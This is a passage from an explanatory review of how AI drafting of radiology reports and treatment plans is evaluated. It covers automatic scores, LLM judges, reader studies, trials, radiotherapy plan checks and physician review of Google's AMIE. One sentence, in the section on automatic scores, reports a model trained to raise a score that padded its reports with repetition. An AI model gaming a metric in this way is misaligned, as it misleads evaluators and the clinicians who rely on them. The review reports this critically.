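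The result was different for 80 people who answered logic questions from the US law school entrance exam. The AI, ChatGPT-5, was right on six of the ten questions. People who saw only its answer agreed with it on 62.5% of the questions it got right, and found the correct answer on 27.5% of those it got wrong. With a written explanation from the same model, the figures were 89.2% and 47.5%. People who saw the explanation therefore discriminated better, as they accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones. Explanations written by experts helped less.

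The most likely reason is that a logic question contains all the evidence needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of the explanation with the passage and notice when one doesn't follow. The visual puzzle also contains everything needed to solve it, but an explanation in words may be harder to check when it describes shapes than when it describes an argument. Each group had only 20 people, and none of them answered medical questions, so the result needs repeating with clinicians. Even with explanations, participants failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

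### From one diagnosis to a full report

These results may not carry over to drafted reports, because none of the experiments had clinicians correct a full draft. Jabbour's clinicians, the neurosurgeons and Xu's participants judged the output of classifiers, which choose from a set of labels, and Prinster's simulated system gave much the same kind of advice. Spitzer's radiologists used a language model but still had only one main diagnosis to accept or reject per case.

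A full report takes longer to check. If a draft contains 12 statements and each explanation takes ten seconds to read, reading them all takes two minutes. The head of emergency radiology at Northwestern used to spend 75 seconds on a report. She would probably skip most of the explanations, as some of Naiseh's participants did, and read only those for statements she already doubted.

Explanations of individual sentences also can't reveal an omission. In the invented X-ray draft, a good explanation of "hazy opacity" might even keep the radiologist's attention on the right lung, away from the missed nodule in the left, but none of these experiments measured this effect.

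Some statements in a report, however, resemble the logic questions. If a report's conclusion recommends a biopsy because a nodule has grown, a reader can check that reasoning against the measurements in the findings. An explanation might help her notice that the measurements don't show growth, but it would help less with checking the measurements themselves, since she would have to go back to the image. The physicians in the citation study by Chanda and colleagues also had text to check, yet they often gave up right answers when a passage seemed to support a wrong one. Readers can therefore still accept wrong output with the evidence in front of them if they misjudge what it shows.

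Cancer staging is a little closer to a report, because the stage depends on several findings at once. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* describes interviews with radiologists who had used three types of explanation. The first let them verify individual lesions but not how the system combined the lesions into a stage. The second followed their usual clinical reasoning, and they trusted it most. The third, a more abstract display, lowered their confidence when they detected errors in the overall decision, but they found it hard to interpret and not very useful. A hospital that asked these radiologists which explanation they trusted most would probably not have chosen the third.

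## What testing should come before a system drafts reports?

Before a hospital lets software draft reports for real patients, it should know how often the drafts are wrong, whether clinicians sign better or worse reports with them, and whether both results hold for its own patients. Evaluators usually begin with automatic scores, which are cheap, and then ask experts to rate drafts without telling them who wrote each one. Reader studies, live use and randomised trials come next. They cost more but come closer to measuring what matters for patients. At least one team published a randomised trial of drafting X-ray reports in 2026, but the trial didn't measure whether patients were better off.

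### Automatic scores

An automatic score compares a draft with a reference, usually the report that a radiologist signed for the same scan. The oldest scores count shared words. Suppose a patient has no pneumothorax (collapsed lung), and two invented drafts describe the film:

- Reference: "Heart size is normal and there is no pneumothorax."
- Wrong draft: "Heart size is normal and there is pneumothorax."
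- Correct draft: "The cardiac silhouette is not enlarged. No collapsed lung."

All eight words of the wrong draft appear in the reference and cover eight of its nine words, which gives an F1 score of 0.94. The correct draft shares only "is" and "no" with the reference and scores 0.22. Word overlap therefore ranks a dangerous mistake far above a harmless change of wording.

Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *RadMatch*, compare reports finding by finding instead. Their software works in three steps:

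1. A language model splits each report into single findings and labels each one normal or abnormal. The reference yields "normal heart size" and "no pneumothorax". The wrong draft yields "normal heart size" and "pneumothorax".
2. The model pairs findings about the same thing, even if they contradict each other, so "no pneumothorax" and "pneumothorax" form a pair.
3. Fixed rules and the model grade the differences within each pair. Here, a rule detects that one finding is normal and the other abnormal. The error takes the urgency of the more urgent finding, so it counts as clinically significant.

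The wrong draft now has one significant error and the correct draft has none. The software also stores each pair, so a radiologist who doubts a score can look up the findings behind it.

To test whether scores like this agree with radiologists, Corbière and colleagues had a language model write three versions of each of 100 CT reports and plant up to seven errors in each. Two radiologists from a group of four then independently compared each version with the original. The radiologists logged 1,582 errors in 600 readings and rated only 29% clinically significant, although the researchers had intended every planted error to be significant.

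These figures don't measure how often real drafts are wrong, because the researchers chose how many errors to plant. The total can also count the same error twice, once for each reader. But the 29% is a reason for caution when testing clinicians with planted errors, since the people who plant them may misjudge which ones matter.

Corbière and colleagues, most of whom work for the vendor Raidium, scored 13 models that draft CT reports and 10 that draft chest X-ray reports. They compared each model with a fixed template that describes a normal scan whatever the image shows. Several X-ray models beat the template, but most CT models did worse because they added more unsupported findings than correct ones. A hospital should ask vendors for this comparison, since a radiologist without AI can start from such a template.

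Every score of this kind depends on the accuracy of the reference. RadMatch treats an abnormality as absent if the reference doesn't mention it. If the radiologist in the earlier example had missed the nodule, the draft would have lost marks for correctly reporting it.

Scores also depend on the language model that does the grading, often called an LLM judge. Bologna, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation*, measured how well such judges agree with experts, using Kendall's τ:

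τ = (pairs of reports in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

On a test set that covered nine types of imaging, the best single judge without extra training reached 0.46, which means it ranked about 73% of pairs in the same order as the experts, ignoring ties. Another method, which adds up the errors, reached 0.56 on chest X-rays but only 0.20 on the broader set with the same model. Part of that drop may be because the experts counted errors in the chest X-ray set but gave overall marks in the broader one. The judges also tended to miscount errors such as omissions.

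Developers can also raise a score without improving the reports. Corbière and colleagues describe a project in which training a model to raise one score made its reports up to 2.5 times as long, mostly through repetition. Automatic scores are useful for rejecting weak models and comparing versions during development, but a high score isn't enough to justify using a model on patients.

### Blinded expert ratings

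Experts can judge whether a difference in wording matters, but the result depends on which experts evaluators ask. In *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions*, Phadke, Suresh and colleagues (2026) had ten clinicians rate impressions, the short conclusions of radiology reports, for 200 CT scans of cancer patients. Each scan had three impressions: one by the original radiologist, one by a commercial model trained on the hospital's reports, and one by a general-purpose language model.

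Radiologists who hadn't written any of the originals had no preference between the human impressions and the hospital-trained model's. They preferred both to the general-purpose model's by about 30 percentage points. The oncologists, who use such reports to treat patients, had no clear preference among the three. The general-purpose model's impressions averaged 75 words, compared with 41 for the human ones. The radiologists found them far less concise, while the oncologists found them slightly clearer but no more useful. The study had only three oncologists, so it could easily have missed a moderate preference among them.

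The raters' agreement about correctness and usefulness was close to chance (between −0.09 and 0.03, where 1 is perfect). This measure can be low when nearly all ratings are high, so the raters may have disagreed less than it suggests, but the ratings are still weak evidence that the human and AI impressions were equally correct. Seven of the 14 authors list an affiliation with Rad AI, a vendor of software that drafts impressions. The hospital-trained model had also learned from reports by the participating radiologists, and a new customer's model might have fewer reports from its own radiologists to learn from.

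Experience affects ratings too. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) found that residents and senior radiologists both rated original reports above AI drafts, but the gap was wider among the seniors. The paper suggests that seniors may be better at finding the errors. If so, a vendor could get higher ratings by recruiting junior raters.

A result can also look better than it is when the definition of an acceptable report is loose or the number of separate cases is small. Lim and colleagues used a standard definition that included reports needing minor revision and a stricter one that excluded them. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a chest X-ray study in which raters accepted 70.5% of AI reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports. Each figure comes from 8,580 ratings, but there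 were far fewer reports because several raters judged the same ones.

### Reader studies

A reader study tests what clinicians do with drafts, which ratings of the raw drafts don't show. Clinicians report the same cases with and without drafts, and researchers compare the results.

In a 2025 *Radiology* paper, Eun Kyoung Hong and colleagues had five radiologists report 758 chest X-rays, first without AI and then with drafts from AIRead. According to AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study*, average reading time fell from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds. In a subset of 258 films, the radiologists also detected more of some kinds of abnormality. For example, they found 87.4% of pleural lesions (abnormalities of the lining around the lungs) with drafts and 77.7% without. The research team included employees of the company behind AIRead.

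Because the session without drafts came first, practice or memory of the films could account for part of the improvement. *Astra* (2026), a study of a model that drafts CT reports, used a crossover design to avoid this. Each radiologist reported half of the scans with drafts and half without, and swapped after two weeks, so practice affected both conditions about equally. Two senior radiologists then scored the reports without knowing which had started as drafts. Only one of them scored each body region, so the scores depend heavily on their individual standards.

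Drafts can also make radiologists agree more without making them more accurate. For one film in Hong's study, three of the five radiologists initially reported a nodule. The draft described "granulomatous calcifications", which are usually harmless scars, and four of the five then used that term. This improved the reports if the draft was right, but if it was wrong, four radiologists made the same mistake.

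*First Evaluation of AI-Assisted Preliminary Report Drafting in Abdomen–Pelvis CT*, by Rajpurkar, Jindal and colleagues, evaluates software from the vendor a2z Radiology AI. Seven radiologists reported 50 CT scans, with AI drafts for alternate blocks of five. When the other readers' consensus was that a scan showed an urgent finding, a radiologist reported it 86% of the time with a draft and 63% without. But some of those other readers had probably seen the same draft, which would raise agreement even if the draft was wrong. A better reference would be the findings of a later operation or a panel that had never seen the drafts.

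Researchers can also plant errors in a reader study, as Biro's team did with replies to patients, because no patient depends on the reports.

### Live use

Live studies show how clinicians use drafts amid interruptions and backlogs. At Northwestern, Huang and colleagues compared 11,980 radiographs that radiologists reported using AI drafts with 11,980 from before the same radiologists started using drafts. Average documentation time fell 15.5%, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds. The radiologists' colleagues reviewed 800 of the reports and found no difference in accuracy.

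Nobody assigned the drafts at random, so something else may explain part of the time saved. The whole department might have become faster, but Huang and colleagues found no clear change in the times of a control group of radiologists who didn't use drafts. Radiologists could also choose when to use a draft. If they used drafts mainly for simple films, they would have reported those films faster even without a draft.

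Results from Columbia University suggest that this kind of selection can matter a great deal. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages do little for provider burnout* reports that response times were 29.5% shorter when clinicians used an AI draft, but that overall response times rose by 8.6% after the hospital introduced the tool. Clinicians may have used drafts mostly for easy messages and spent extra time reading drafts they discarded. The rise could also have other causes, such as a growing number of messages.

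A larger sample doesn't remove this kind of bias. Carey (2025), in *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time*, describes a study of 52,230 CT scans in which Huang's team estimated that drafts saved 5.7 minutes per report. The team again compared reports written with drafts with earlier ones by the same radiologists. A comparison group helps more, as in *Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency in Chest Computed Tomography*, which covers 185,044 scans in Beijing. With such a group, researchers can calculate:

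effect = (change in the group with AI) − (change in the group without AI)

This removes trends that affect both groups equally, but not changes that affect only one. In Beijing, one hospital adopted the software earlier than the others and so contributed more of the later patients.

The finding of "no difference" in quality at Northwestern is also less certain than it sounds. The reviewers all agreed about accuracy on only 61% of reports. Radiologists issued an addendum, a correction to a signed report, for 16 reports before the drafts were introduced and 17 with them. These numbers are so small that the true rate could have halved or doubled, and they leave out errors that nobody noticed.

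In November 2026, Aidoc released results from more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases. Subspecialist radiologists reviewed the reports without knowing which had involved Aidoc's drafting software (Imaging Technology News, *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI*, 2026). *AI Drafts Cut Radiology Report Errors* (Yesil, 2026) reports that clinically significant discrepancies fell by 45% for CT and 31% for chest X-rays. This is encouraging because it concerns errors rather than speed, but the results come from the vendor of a product still under investigation. The percentages also don't show how many errors the drafts prevented. A 45% fall could mean 9 fewer per 1,000 reports (from 20 to 11) or 90 fewer (from 200 to 110).

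Researchers should measure time savings directly, because clinicians overestimate how much time AI drafts save them. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* describes a ten-week pilot at Stanford in which 11 hospital doctors received AI-drafted discharge summaries. Nearly a third of clinicians estimated that they saved more than 15 minutes per summary, but the measured average was 2.9 minutes, which could have been due to chance. The doctors used the drafts for 57% of discharges and reported omissions in 25 of the 100 drafts they rated.

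### Randomised trials

In a randomised trial, clinicians are randomly assigned to work with or without drafts, so they can't save the drafts for easy cases. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, did this with 20 junior radiologists at three Chinese hospitals. One radiologist from each group reported each film, for 296 patients. A senior radiologist then reviewed the two reports and finalised one for the patient.

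Experts rated the reports written with drafts 4.36 out of 5 on average, and those written without 4.12. The time savings can be compared with those from the earlier studies:

| Study | Comparison | Without drafts | With drafts | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Same radiologists, without drafts first | 34.2 s | 19.8 s | 42% |
| Huang and colleagues | Same radiologists, before and after introduction | 189.2 s | 159.8 s | 15.5% |
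| Bai and colleagues | Radiologists randomly assigned to two groups | 147.6 s | 120.6 s | 18.3% |

The three designs have different weaknesses, so we can be fairly confident that drafts save time on X-rays, but less sure how much. Bai and colleagues randomised 20 radiologists but analysed the results as 296 independent pairs of reports. With ten people in each group, one or two unusually fast radiologists could shift the average, so the published confidence interval is too narrow.

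The trial is less informative about errors. Radiologists with drafts diagnosed pneumonia in 52.4% of the patients, while those without drafts diagnosed it in 36.1% of the same patients, a difference of about 48 people. Bai and colleagues suggest that the drafts gave junior radiologists the confidence to turn a possible diagnosis into a definite one. This helps patients who have pneumonia but may lead to unnecessary antibiotics for those who don't. The diagnosis rates alone can't show whether more of the additional diagnoses were right or wrong.

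The main trial also left out patients with earlier chest X-rays, so it didn't test cases like the 71-year-old's.

The trial couldn't have shown an effect on patients' health, because every patient had a report from each group and a senior radiologist checked both. TrialX's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Radiologists' Performance in Radiology Report Writing* lists another randomised trial as recruiting, but that trial's stated aims are also better performance and better reports.

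A trial of patient outcomes would have to randomise patients, shifts or hospitals and then count events such as delayed diagnoses and unnecessary treatment. It would also have to be large. If wrong reports harm 2 in 1,000 patients and drafts raise this to 3 in 1,000, researchers would need about 39,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, and more if they randomised whole shifts or hospitals. A big health system could run a trial of this size, since the Northwestern study drew on about 299,000 radiographs.

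### Local tests and subgroups

Good results elsewhere may not hold in a new hospital with different patients, scanners and reporting habits. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* reports that at least half of the raters considered the AI report as good as or better than the clinician's in 77.7% of cases from one dataset but only 56.1% from another.

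A hospital can test the software on its own patients without risk by running it silently, so that it processes current scans but clinicians don't see the output. Russo's *AI catches aneurysms hiding in brain scans* describes a silent test at Northwell Health, a US hospital network. The software in that test flags aneurysms rather than drafting reports, but the method would be the same. Researchers ran it on 3,856 scans and had independent specialists review every case where it disagreed with the radiologist.

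The software flagged 101 aneurysms that weren't in the radiologists' reports, and the specialists confirmed 55 of them. If the researchers had treated the signed reports as correct, they would have counted all 101 as false alarms. The radiologists found 30 aneurysms that the software missed. The specialists reviewed only disagreements, so they couldn't find aneurysms that both had missed, and the true detection rates are probably lower than the reported 84.6% for the software and 71.8% for the radiologists.

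A local test should also report results for separate groups of patients, because an average can hide a group for which the software works badly. Suppose drafts contain a serious error for 2% of 900 patients without implanted devices and 10% of 100 patients with them. The overall rate is 2.8%, close to the rate for most patients. Other groups worth checking include children, patients with earlier scans and patients scanned on portable machines.

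Results for small groups are imprecise even when the whole test is large. Northwestern silently tested its pneumothorax alerts on 97,651 radiographs, but only 33 showed the kind of unexpected, urgent pneumothorax the system was meant to find. It flagged 24 of them, or 72.7% (95% confidence interval about 56% to 85%). Splitting the 33 cases by age or sex would leave too few in each group to conclude much.

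### What does a clean test prove?

If reviewers find no serious errors in a sample of reports, the true error rate may still be above zero. Suppose a share p of reports contains a serious error. The chance that n randomly chosen reports are all free of serious errors is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The highest serious-error rate reasonably compatible with a clean sample is the one that would produce such a sample only 5% of the time. Setting the chance of a clean sample, (1 − p)^n, equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 300 clean reports, the rate could be as high as about 1%, so a hospital that signs 100,000 reports a year could have about 1,000 with a serious error. To show that the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, reviewers would need about 3,000 clean reports.

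If they find one serious error in 300 reports, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%. For very small samples, the exact formula works better than the rule. In Ontario's purchasing tests, each vendor submitted two notes, and two clean notes are compatible with an error rate of up to 78%.

The rule assumes that reviewers find every serious error. If they find only half, 300 apparently clean reports are compatible with an error rate of about 2%. Each report also counts only once, so if three radiologists rate the same 100 reports, the sample size is 100 and the limit is 3%. The same calculation applies to subgroups, so if only 30 of the 300 patients have implanted devices, the limit for them is about 10%. A clean test applies only to the version of the system that the hospital tested.

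### What should developers disclose?

A hospital can judge a vendor's tests only if it knows how the vendor ran them. A model card, the short summary that Mingels showed to clinicians, is one place for this information. Imanov, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency-First Medical Language Models*, propose a clinical version. This little-known preprint demonstrates the card only on a model for synthetic notes, but the list of contents is sensible:

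- The intended users and task, the decisions the model may inform, and the uses to avoid.
- The sources of the training data and how the developers filtered them.
- Test results with confidence intervals and separate figures for subgroups.
- Known types of error, including fabrications, omissions and unsafe summaries.
- Plans for monitoring, updates and a return to an earlier version if a new one performs worse.

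For a system that drafts X-ray reports, the card should also state whether the model receives earlier films.

Reporting guidelines set out what researchers should disclose when they publish a study. TRIPOD-LLM (2025), which covers studies of language models in health care, lists details such as the exact model version, the prompts, the data, and how people judged the output. DECIDE-AI (2022), which covers early trials of AI in live clinical settings, includes who used the system, how they learned to use it, how often they followed its advice, what errors occurred, and whether the developers changed the system during the study. For drafting software, these disclosures would include the share of drafts that clinicians corrected.

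These guidelines make weaknesses easier to find but don't set a minimum standard of evidence. Bai and colleagues state that they followed CONSORT-AI, the guideline for randomised trials of AI, so readers can easily see that they excluded patients with earlier films. A hospital would still have to test the software on those patients itself.

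## What more does a treatment plan need?

A treatment plan needs the same checks as a report, plus reasons for choosing one action over the others. A radiologist who doubts the word "unchanged" can check the earlier scan, but a doctor who doubts a recommendation to operate can't look up the answer. She may not find out afterwards either, because nobody sees how the other treatments would have worked for that patient. Two experts can also agree on every fact about a patient and still recommend different treatments, for example because one cares more about prolonging life and the other about avoiding side effects.

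A reviewer therefore needs five things from a drafted plan:

- The patient facts it uses, such as allergies, kidney function and current drugs, with the source and date of each.
- The guideline or trial it relies on, and whether that evidence covers patients like this one.
- The alternatives it rejects, including no treatment, and why.
- The expected benefit and harm, in numbers where they exist.
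- What would change the advice, such as a test result or the patient's own preference.

A clinician can check the patient facts and the guideline in a treatment plan against their sources, as she would with a report. She will find it harder to check whether alternative treatments were considered. A plan produced without considering surgery can look the same as one produced after rejecting surgery for a good reason.

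### Recalculating a radiotherapy plan

Much of a radiotherapy plan can be checked independently because it is arithmetic. An oncologist outlines the tumour and the nearby organs on a CT scan and prescribes a dose in gray (Gy), the unit of absorbed radiation. A human planner or a program then chooses the angles, shapes and strengths of the beams to give the tumour the prescribed dose and the organs as little as possible.

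A second program can recalculate the dose from those beam settings. If the plan gives 60.0 Gy at the centre of the tumour and the recalculation gives 60.6 Gy, they differ by only 1%. If the recalculation gives 65 Gy, someone has to explain the difference before treatment starts. Staff can also deliver the plan to a phantom, a dummy fitted with radiation detectors. *A Prospective Study of Machine Learning-Assisted Radiotherapy Planning* (Tsang, Tsui and colleagues, 2024) describes the process at Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto, where a physicist and a second planner check the chosen plan, staff test it on a phantom, and the oncologist gives final approval.

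These checks show whether the treatment machine will deliver the planned dose, but not whether the plan aims at the right target. Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, tested what happens when a plan aims at the wrong one. They used the Radiation Planning Assistant, a program from MD Anderson Cancer Center that outlines organs and plans beams automatically. The user enters the dose and a margin, which is extra tissue around the prostate that allows for movement and imprecise positioning. The protocol required a margin of 4 mm at the back and 6 mm everywhere else. For four of 20 patients, the researchers deliberately entered 3 mm in every direction.

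The resulting plans met the dose goals for the target that the researchers had entered, but not for the target that the protocol required. The protocol required a dose of 57 Gy to reach at least 98% of the prostate target. The median for this measure was 59.0 Gy with the wrong margin and 56.2 Gy with the right one. Recalculating the dose would have confirmed the beam settings but would not have revealed the mistake.

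Five physicists reviewed all 20 plans, four of which had a wrong margin. Two never commented on margins and so missed all four errors. The other three found all four, but also flagged 6, 11 and 14 of the 16 correct margins. For the physicist with 14 false alarms, only 4 of 18 flags were right (22%), which is hardly better than the 20% expected from flagging plans at random.

The physicists found about 80% of the wrong prescriptions, with no false alarms. A prescription is probably easier to check because it only requires comparing two numbers, while a margin has to be measured in three dimensions, and different programs draw it slightly differently. The physicists also didn't have the form on which the user had entered the margin. Showing them the form might not be enough, though. In half of the cases, the name of the target already included "StandardMargin" or "NonStandardMargin", and this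 didn't help, possibly because reviewers overlook information where they don't expect to find it.

Reviewers can use a checklist to know where to look for errors in a treatment plan. In *Development and validation of a checklist* (Nealon, Court and colleagues, 2022), eight physicists found 27 of 40 planted errors (68%) in automated plans without a checklist and 35 of 40 (88%) with one. They always used the checklist in the second round, so practice may explain part of the gain. Among 14 randomly assigned trainees, the rates were 53% without the checklist and 70% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The physicists complained that the 90-item list was too long, and the researchers cut it to 18 items.

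Reviewers need the right training too. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, Nealon, Douglas and colleagues had people without training in checking organ outlines approve them, and nobody caught any of the errors. Court and colleagues are now trying to stop users from entering wrong margins, with defaults for each hospital and an alert when a user changes them.

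### From simulation to real patients

Clinicians may judge a plan differently once a patient depends on it. Chris McIntosh and colleagues tested this at Princess Margaret (*Nature Medicine*, 2021). Oncologists compared a machine-made plan with a human-made one for each patient with prostate cancer, without knowing which was which. In a simulation with past patients, they chose the machine's plan 83% of the time. That fell to 61% when the chosen plan would be used for treatment, according to the abstract on cancer.fr. The share of machine plans they considered acceptable fell much less, from 92% to 86%.

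Each phase had 50 patients, according to UroToday's *ASTRO 2022* (2022), a report on a talk by McIntosh's co-author Alejandro Berlin. With so few patients, the true drop could be between about 5 and 39 percentage points. Seven oncologists took part in the simulation and nine in the second phase, so differences between individual doctors may also have contributed to the drop.

Berlin's explanation was human misjudgement. The machine's plan was better in about 80% of cases in both phases, but the oncologists chose this better plan 92% of the time in the simulation and 71% of the time in practice. *Exploring the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Management of Prostate Cancer* describes the better plan as superior both on measurements and in a consensus review. If those criteria captured everything that matters, the oncologists made worse choices in practice. But the percentages also fit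 another explanation, that an oncologist who is about to treat someone notices things the criteria leave out, such as a bowel problem that makes a slightly higher dose to the rectum unacceptable.

Later studies found no clear sign of resistance to machine-made plans. According to UroToday, oncologists at the hospital chose machine plans for about 80% of the next hundred or so patients. This figure comes from a conference talk, and the oncologists apparently had two machine plans to choose from for each patient, which would raise the share of machine plans chosen even if they had no preference.

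Tsang and colleagues ran a more careful test at the same hospital with 61 patients who had brain tumours. The treating oncologist usually chose from two human plans and one machine plan, without knowing which was which, and the patient then received the chosen plan. Machine plans made up 34.5% of the options and 36.1% of the plans chosen, so the oncologists neither preferred nor avoided them. They considered 54 of 58 machine plans and 103 of 110 human plans acceptable. The study had no simulation phase, so it can't show whether oncologists would have favoured the machine plans more if their choice hadn't affected a patient's treatment.

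*Clinical implementation of an automated VMAT treatment planning script* (Kovalchuk, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared 500 automated plans for head and neck cancer at Stanford with 500 manual plans from earlier years. The automated plans covered the tumour equally well and gave less radiation to many nearby organs. For example, the mean dose to the large salivary gland on the tumour's side fell from 34.0 to 30.0 Gy. Other improvements at the hospital between the two periods may have contributed. A lower dose to this gland should mean less dry mouth, but the study didn't measure symptoms.

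The largest test so far is ARCHERY, a study of the Radiation Planning Assistant with more than 1,000 patients in India, South Africa, Jordan and Malaysia. The software produced high-quality plans for more than 95% of cervical cancer cases and 85% of prostate cancer cases, according to King's College London's *AI tool for radiotherapy shows promise in global effort* (2026). These results are not yet published in full. Local teams treated every patient with their own manual plan, according to the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence tool to automate radiotherapy treatment* (2022). ARCHERY can therefore show that the software's outlines and doses meet international standards, but not what happens to patients who receive its plans.

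None of these studies compared cure rates or side effects. A hospital can use them to argue that automated plans are about as good as manual ones by the measures oncologists already use. That is reasonable evidence for a treatment whose dose and effect have a fairly well understood relation, but most other treatments lack comparable measures.

### Physicians reviewing an AI system's plans

When there is no dose to recalculate, the main safeguard is a physician's judgement. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested this safeguard with AMIE, a medical chatbot from Google. All but one of the researchers work at Google.

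Actors played patients in 60 invented cases. In each case, the actor had separate text chats with AMIE, with a primary care physician who had only a few years' experience, and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. None of the three was allowed to give the patient a diagnosis or personal advice. Each wrote a note with a diagnosis and a plan, and drafted a message to the patient.

A more experienced physician then reviewed the note beside the full transcript, without knowing who had written the note. She could edit any part of it, and then either send the message or ask for another consultation. Independent physicians rated her decision and the notes before and after her edits. An AI rater also compared the diagnoses and plans with reference answers for each case.

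| | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Less experienced physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely diagnosis was correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Share of the reference next steps in the plan | 38.5% | 34.1% | 32.9% |
| Reviewer approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

AMIE usually had the right diagnosis, but its plans contained fewer than two in five of the reference next steps. Some of those steps may be optional, and the clinicians included even fewer. Still, a hospital that tests only a system's diagnoses would learn little about its plans.

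Reviewing AMIE's work took physicians about 40% less time than a full consultation by text had taken in an earlier study. It took slightly longer than reviewing the clinicians' work, probably because AMIE's notes were much longer.

The reviewers' edits improved the diagnostic part of AMIE's notes in 4 of the 60 cases and made it worse in 13. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that the reviewers and the independent raters may have had different purposes in mind, such as billing or communicating with the patient. If so, some of the edits that lowered the ratings may have been sensible.

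Vedadi and colleagues report a fabrication rate of 12.5% for AMIE, 21% for the less experienced physicians and 14.3% for the other clinicians. In one case, AMIE missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore considered an inflamed gallbladder less likely. The researchers report that the reviewing physicians could consistently correct such errors, but the results don't show how many errors got through. The independent physicians rated the reviewer's decision favourably in only half of AMIE's cases, and their most common criticism was that the reviewer hadn't edited the notes appropriately. The 93.3% approval rate therefore overstates how well the review worked.

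The comparison with clinicians is also weaker than it looks, because the clinicians had no training in taking a history by text while withholding advice. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates how well clinicians perform. The study gives better evidence about the review itself, because a physician who knows she is deciding whether to approve a note is doing much the same job as she would in a real clinic.

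### Tumour boards and the limits of agreement

For many cancers, a group of specialists called a tumour board decides on treatment. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which the company has since withdrawn, was the best-known early attempt to automate such advice. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained it, and hospitals elsewhere then measured how often its advice matched their own boards' decisions. In 2018, Somashekhar and colleagues reported 93% agreement for 638 breast cancer patients in Bengaluru, India, counting a match if the board's choice was among the treatments that Watson either recommended or listed for consideration.

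High agreement didn't prove that patients would do better with Watson's advice. If 90 of 100 patients have an obvious standard treatment, a program can be wrong about the other ten and still agree with the board 90% of the time. The board could also be wrong, and then agreement means both made the same mistake. And if a program only repeats what the board would have decided, it may save time but can't improve the treatment.

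*LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* (Pakull, Bender and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on the narrower task of explaining a board's decision. Molecular tumour boards choose drugs according to the genetic changes in a patient's cancer, and their written conclusions are too technical for most patients. The models rewrote these conclusions as letters in plain German. Seven oncologists then checked 50 letters by Meta's Llama 3.3, which had the best automatic scores and can run on a hospital's own computers.

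The model wrote two letters for each of 25 patients. For one letter it received only instructions, and for the other it also received examples written by an expert. With the examples, the letters' word overlap with the expert's letters rose from 0.53 to 0.67 (1 is a perfect match). But the number of letters with at least one critical error, meaning one that could harm the patient, rose from 5 of 25 to 10 of 25.

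This increase could be due to chance, but the examples may have caused it. According to the oncologists' notes, the model had copied details from the examples in six letters, such as a drug not meant for the patient or the name of an unrelated trial. Other critical errors, including omitting genetic counselling or a possible trial, occurred with and without examples.

A clinician can find a copied drug by comparing the letter with the board's conclusions, but the patient usually can't. A confidently worded letter that recommends the wrong drug could undo a good decision by the board. In slightly more than half of their ratings, the oncologists judged the effort of correcting a letter to be low or very low. This is compatible with the critical errors, because a wrong drug name takes seconds to correct once someone notices it.

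### One plan, checked item by item

Return to the invented 71-year-old woman with fever and cough. Suppose the radiologist deletes "unchanged" from the X-ray draft but misses the nodule, and another program then uses the signed report and the patient's record to draft a plan:

> Mild pneumonia (CURB-65 score 1). Discharge with clarithromycin 500 mg twice daily for five days. No further imaging needed.

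CURB-65 is a severity score that gives one point each for confusion, high blood urea, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or over. The emergency doctor compares the draft with the five items:

| Item | What the doctor finds | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Patient facts | The score includes the patient's age, but her urea result isn't back yet. The record lists a penicillin allergy and simvastatin, a cholesterol drug. | Waits for the result and confirms the allergy and the drug with the patient |
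| Guideline | The draft names none. | Opens the current pneumonia guideline and checks that clarithromycin is an option for patients with this allergy |
| Alternatives | The draft mentions neither hospital admission nor another antibiotic. | Considers doxycycline, which also suits patients with a penicillin allergy |
| Benefit and harm | The draft gives neither. Clarithromycin can raise the level of simvastatin in the blood and cause serious muscle damage. | Chooses doxycycline |
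| What would change the advice | The draft doesn't mention anything. | Plans to discuss admission if the urea is high, and tells the patient when to come back |

The missing urea result could raise the score from 1 to 2. In the research that introduced CURB-65, about 1.5% of patients with a score of 0 or 1 died within 30 days, compared with about 9% of those with a score of 2. The score in the draft counts the unknown result as normal, with no note to the doctor.

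None of the five items reveals the nodule. "No further imaging needed" is consistent with the signed report, but the report is wrong. The doctor finds the nodule only because she looks at the film herself, and she then adds a CT scan to the plan.

The urea result comes back normal. Besides the reasons and the alternatives, the patient now needs to know what could go wrong and what is still uncertain. Naming the allergy and the simvastatin gives her a chance to correct the record. The doctor can also tell her in a sentence that AI played a part. Her message might read:

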